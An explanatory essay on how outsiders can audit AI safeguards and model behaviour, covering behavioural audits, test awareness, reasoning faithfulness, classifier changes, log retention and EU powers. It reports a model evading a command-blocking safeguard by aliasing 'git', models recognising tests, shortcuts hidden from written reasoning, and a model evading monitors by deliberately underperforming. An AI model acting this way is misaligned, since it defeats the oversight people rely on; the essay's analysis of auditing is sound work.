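The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards with methods of its own choosing. Anthropic published the institute's conclusions in the system card, including its successes and caveats. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the June suspension. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the researchers' methods, the number of attempts or any failures, so it is much less useful to an outsider than AISI's account.

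Both institutes depend on the developer's cooperation. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give US government partners early access to both safeguards and models, and to assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that the government can test them independently. These commitments are voluntary and concern misuse. They don't include measuring how many harmless requests a new safeguard blocks, the figure the programmer would most like an independent tester to find.

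### Sampling a disposition

A trained-in disposition leaves no log entry when it changes an answer, so auditors have to put the model in many situations and see what it does. Anthropic's broadest test of this kind is its automated behavioral audit, which uses one model to investigate another.

*Automated Behavioral Audit* summarizes a method in which people write descriptions of situations that might bring out bad behavior, and an investigator model acts out each one with the target model. The investigator can write the standing instructions, play the user, make up tool results, and write the start of the target's reply. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A separate judge model scores the target on roughly 30 dimensions, which cover safety, honesty, character and anything that might make the test unreliable. The spring 2026 version had about 1,150 descriptions and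 2,300 sessions for each model.

An investigator might pose as the programmer with the image library, get help with the flaw, and then reveal a plan to break into a competitor's phones. The judge could score whether the model kept helping after that, and whether it had been needlessly uncooperative before. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic reports on both kinds of failure, as well as on the model misleading users and taking worrying actions on its own initiative.

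The audit can still miss rare behavior. If a behavior occurs in a share $p$ of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ sessions is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 2,300 sessions, an auditor has about a 90% chance of seeing a problem that happens once in 1,000 sessions, but only a 21% chance if it happens once in 10,000. The odds are better for problems the scenarios are designed to provoke, but not for problems nobody anticipated.

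Outside auditors don't have the internal traffic that Anthropic searched to find rare behavior in Mythos 5. Anthropic monitored most of its staff's use of the model, along with its test runs, and found that the model got around a restriction to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a safeguard was blocking commands such as "git", a common programming tool, so the model stored the word under the letter G and used that instead.

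Anthropic also had an earlier model, Mythos Preview, review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment for fairness, with access to many of the company's internal Slack channels. Mythos Preview described the draft as fair but noted that Anthropic had limited the detail in a few places for competitive reasons. It also misidentified itself as the model being assessed. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable but slightly more positive than its listed concerns justified. Mythos Preview had more inside information than most auditors could expect to get, but it is Anthropic's own product, so its approval can't replace an outsider's.

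### Models that recognize tests

The audit's biggest weakness is that models can often detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a test, its scores will be higher than its behavior in ordinary use warrants. A classifier that only scores text is much less exposed to this problem.

Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. When AISI and Anthropic asked it to identify tests, it could in many cases. Anthropic then steered the model's activations to make it less aware of testing, and its behavior didn't change dramatically. This is fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 isn't hiding severe misbehavior in the kinds of situation that Anthropic tests. But Anthropic's different measures of test awareness give conflicting results, so it's hard to know how much awareness the steering removed.

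OpenAI has the same difficulty. Its September 2026 safety report on GPT-6 Astra lists test awareness among the limits on what its alignment results can show. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same on most of the company's alignment tests, according to its announcement. But the new model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, according to a system card passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The steady scores could mean that the model's behavior stayed the same, or that its behavior got slightly worse while it got better at recognizing tests.

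Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios. OpenAI now runs monitors for misaligned behavior whenever the publicly released GPT-6 Astra uses tools, which takes significant computing power. This monitoring should produce better evidence than any staged test, but outsiders see only what OpenAI chooses to publish.

### Written reasoning as evidence

An auditor with the right access can look up a classifier's score. The closest equivalent for a trained-in tendency is the model's written reasoning, which may include references to a policy or to a shortcut the model took. That evidence is useful only if the reasoning matches what the model does, and in October 2026 Google published an example of training that made the two match less closely.

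In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to get a high score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports the results, and Cheng (2026) reproduces them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

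An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, its reasoning would have omitted 11 of them at first and 46 later.

In a comparable run after Google removed the penalty on reasoning, the amount of language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run wasn't part of any released model, and the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

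If a developer trains a model to refuse and also penalizes it for mentioning ways around a policy in its reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning them and still get around the policy. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model's reasoning before relying on it, but developers seldom publish those details.

A model's reasoning can fail to match its behavior even when training doesn't penalize the reasoning. Researchers at UK AISI trained models on coding tasks and told them about flaws that they shouldn't exploit, but the models learned to exploit them anyway. One run used a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behavior, and that model's reasoning didn't match what it did. The model trained without the penalty reasoned openly about exploiting the flaws. This comparison of two runs is only preliminary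 evidence, but it suggests that a routine technical choice can make reasoning less reliable.

Reasoning is also becoming harder to monitor in some of the strongest models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and that in tests of monitor evasion it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitors in some tests. Mythos 5's reasoning is denser than that of earlier Claude models and occasionally almost illegible. Anthropic's study of its activations also found that it sometimes reasons about how a grader will score it but almost never writes this down.

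Most outsiders can't read the model's full reasoning, and Anthropic's classifiers block attempts to extract it. This removes some of the evidence that an independent auditor would want.

### Changes since the last test

Anthropic can retrain a classifier without renaming the model. Someone who sent the same coding questions to Fable 5 on June 11 and July 2 would probably have seen more blocks the second time, because Anthropic had added the stricter classifier in between. In the system card, Anthropic calls its Fable 5 results a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates classifiers and standing instructions on a different schedule from models.

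Outsiders can look for changes in a classifier or model by sending a fixed set of questions every week. If a classifier reads only the request, a single changed verdict on identical text shows that something has changed. A model's answers vary by chance, so detecting a change in how often it refuses takes far more work. If a model's refusal rate on a question rose from 20% to 30%, an auditor would need about 290 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

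An auditor who repeatedly sends hundreds of borderline hacking questions looks much like an attacker. The developer may suspend the account, and Anthropic charges for some blocked requests. Regular independent testing would therefore need the developer's permission, or at least a promise not to punish the auditor.

Anthropic's behavioral audit tracks changes between its models. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on the audit, scoring better than Mythos 5 on a variety of measures. It also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 then showed a slight regression in overall misaligned behavior, and this disclosure makes its favorable results easier to believe.

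Changelogs also help, but they mostly record changes to documents. For example, a June 25 entry in the Fable 5 system card corrects the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. The summary and main text had given different risk levels for 16 days.

Models with published weights are the easiest to recheck. Anyone who has the weights of DeepSeek's R1 can repeat a test of its trained-in refusals years later and know that the model hasn't changed.

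### The price of logs

A developer can't investigate an attack spread over many requests unless it keeps the requests. This is one reason Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for its strongest models. The rule also applies when customers use these models through another company's service. Anthropic says that it logs every time a person looks at this data, and that it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

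The retention rule helps Anthropic check its own safeguards, but it kept away at least one outside tester. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of its well-known abstract reasoning puzzles secret so that developers can't train on them. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have held a copy of the puzzles for a month.

Business customers also objected. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes Anthropic's response, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic says the system combines automated safety monitoring with the option to store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic promises "complete privacy", equivalent to keeping no data at all, and plans to release the system in phases from fall 2026.

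ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* calls this a zero data retention policy, which isn't quite right, because the data still exist but are held by someone else. That could improve outside auditing, since a bank with its own records could check which of its employees' requests a classifier had wrongly blocked. It could also let organizations like ARC Prize test a model without handing over their questions. But Anthropic's staff may find it harder to review false positives or to spot an attack that uses several customers' accounts.

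The 30-day limit protects privacy but makes late investigations difficult. If a researcher complains in September about a block in June and nobody saved the request, a reviewer would have to resend it to a classifier that Anthropic has since changed.

### What the EU can inspect

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it can demand what volunteer testers have to ask for. It can require a provider to hand over documentation. If that isn't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict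 or withdraw a model, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act is less clear about separate classifiers. The Commission's power to request access covers "the general-purpose AI model", and a classifier that runs beside the model isn't obviously part of it. But providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for them lists filtering inputs and outputs and training a model to refuse as examples of safety measures. If Anthropic relies on classifiers to make Fable 5 safe enough to release, the Commission has good grounds to examine them. A provider could still dispute how much technical access it must give.

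If the Commission used the ordinary API, it would test the model and its classifiers together and, like the benchmarkers, have trouble separating their effects. To measure what each contributes, it would need access to the model with the classifiers off, as AISI had in July, and preferably the classifiers' scores too.

Even full access might do little to help people whose harmless requests a classifier blocks. The Commission's powers over the most capable models are aimed at large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so its evaluators have more reason to look for harmful requests that get through than for harmless requests that are blocked. The Act doesn't require Anthropic to publish how often its classifiers block harmless questions, and its confidentiality rules may prevent the public from seeing much of what the Commission learns.
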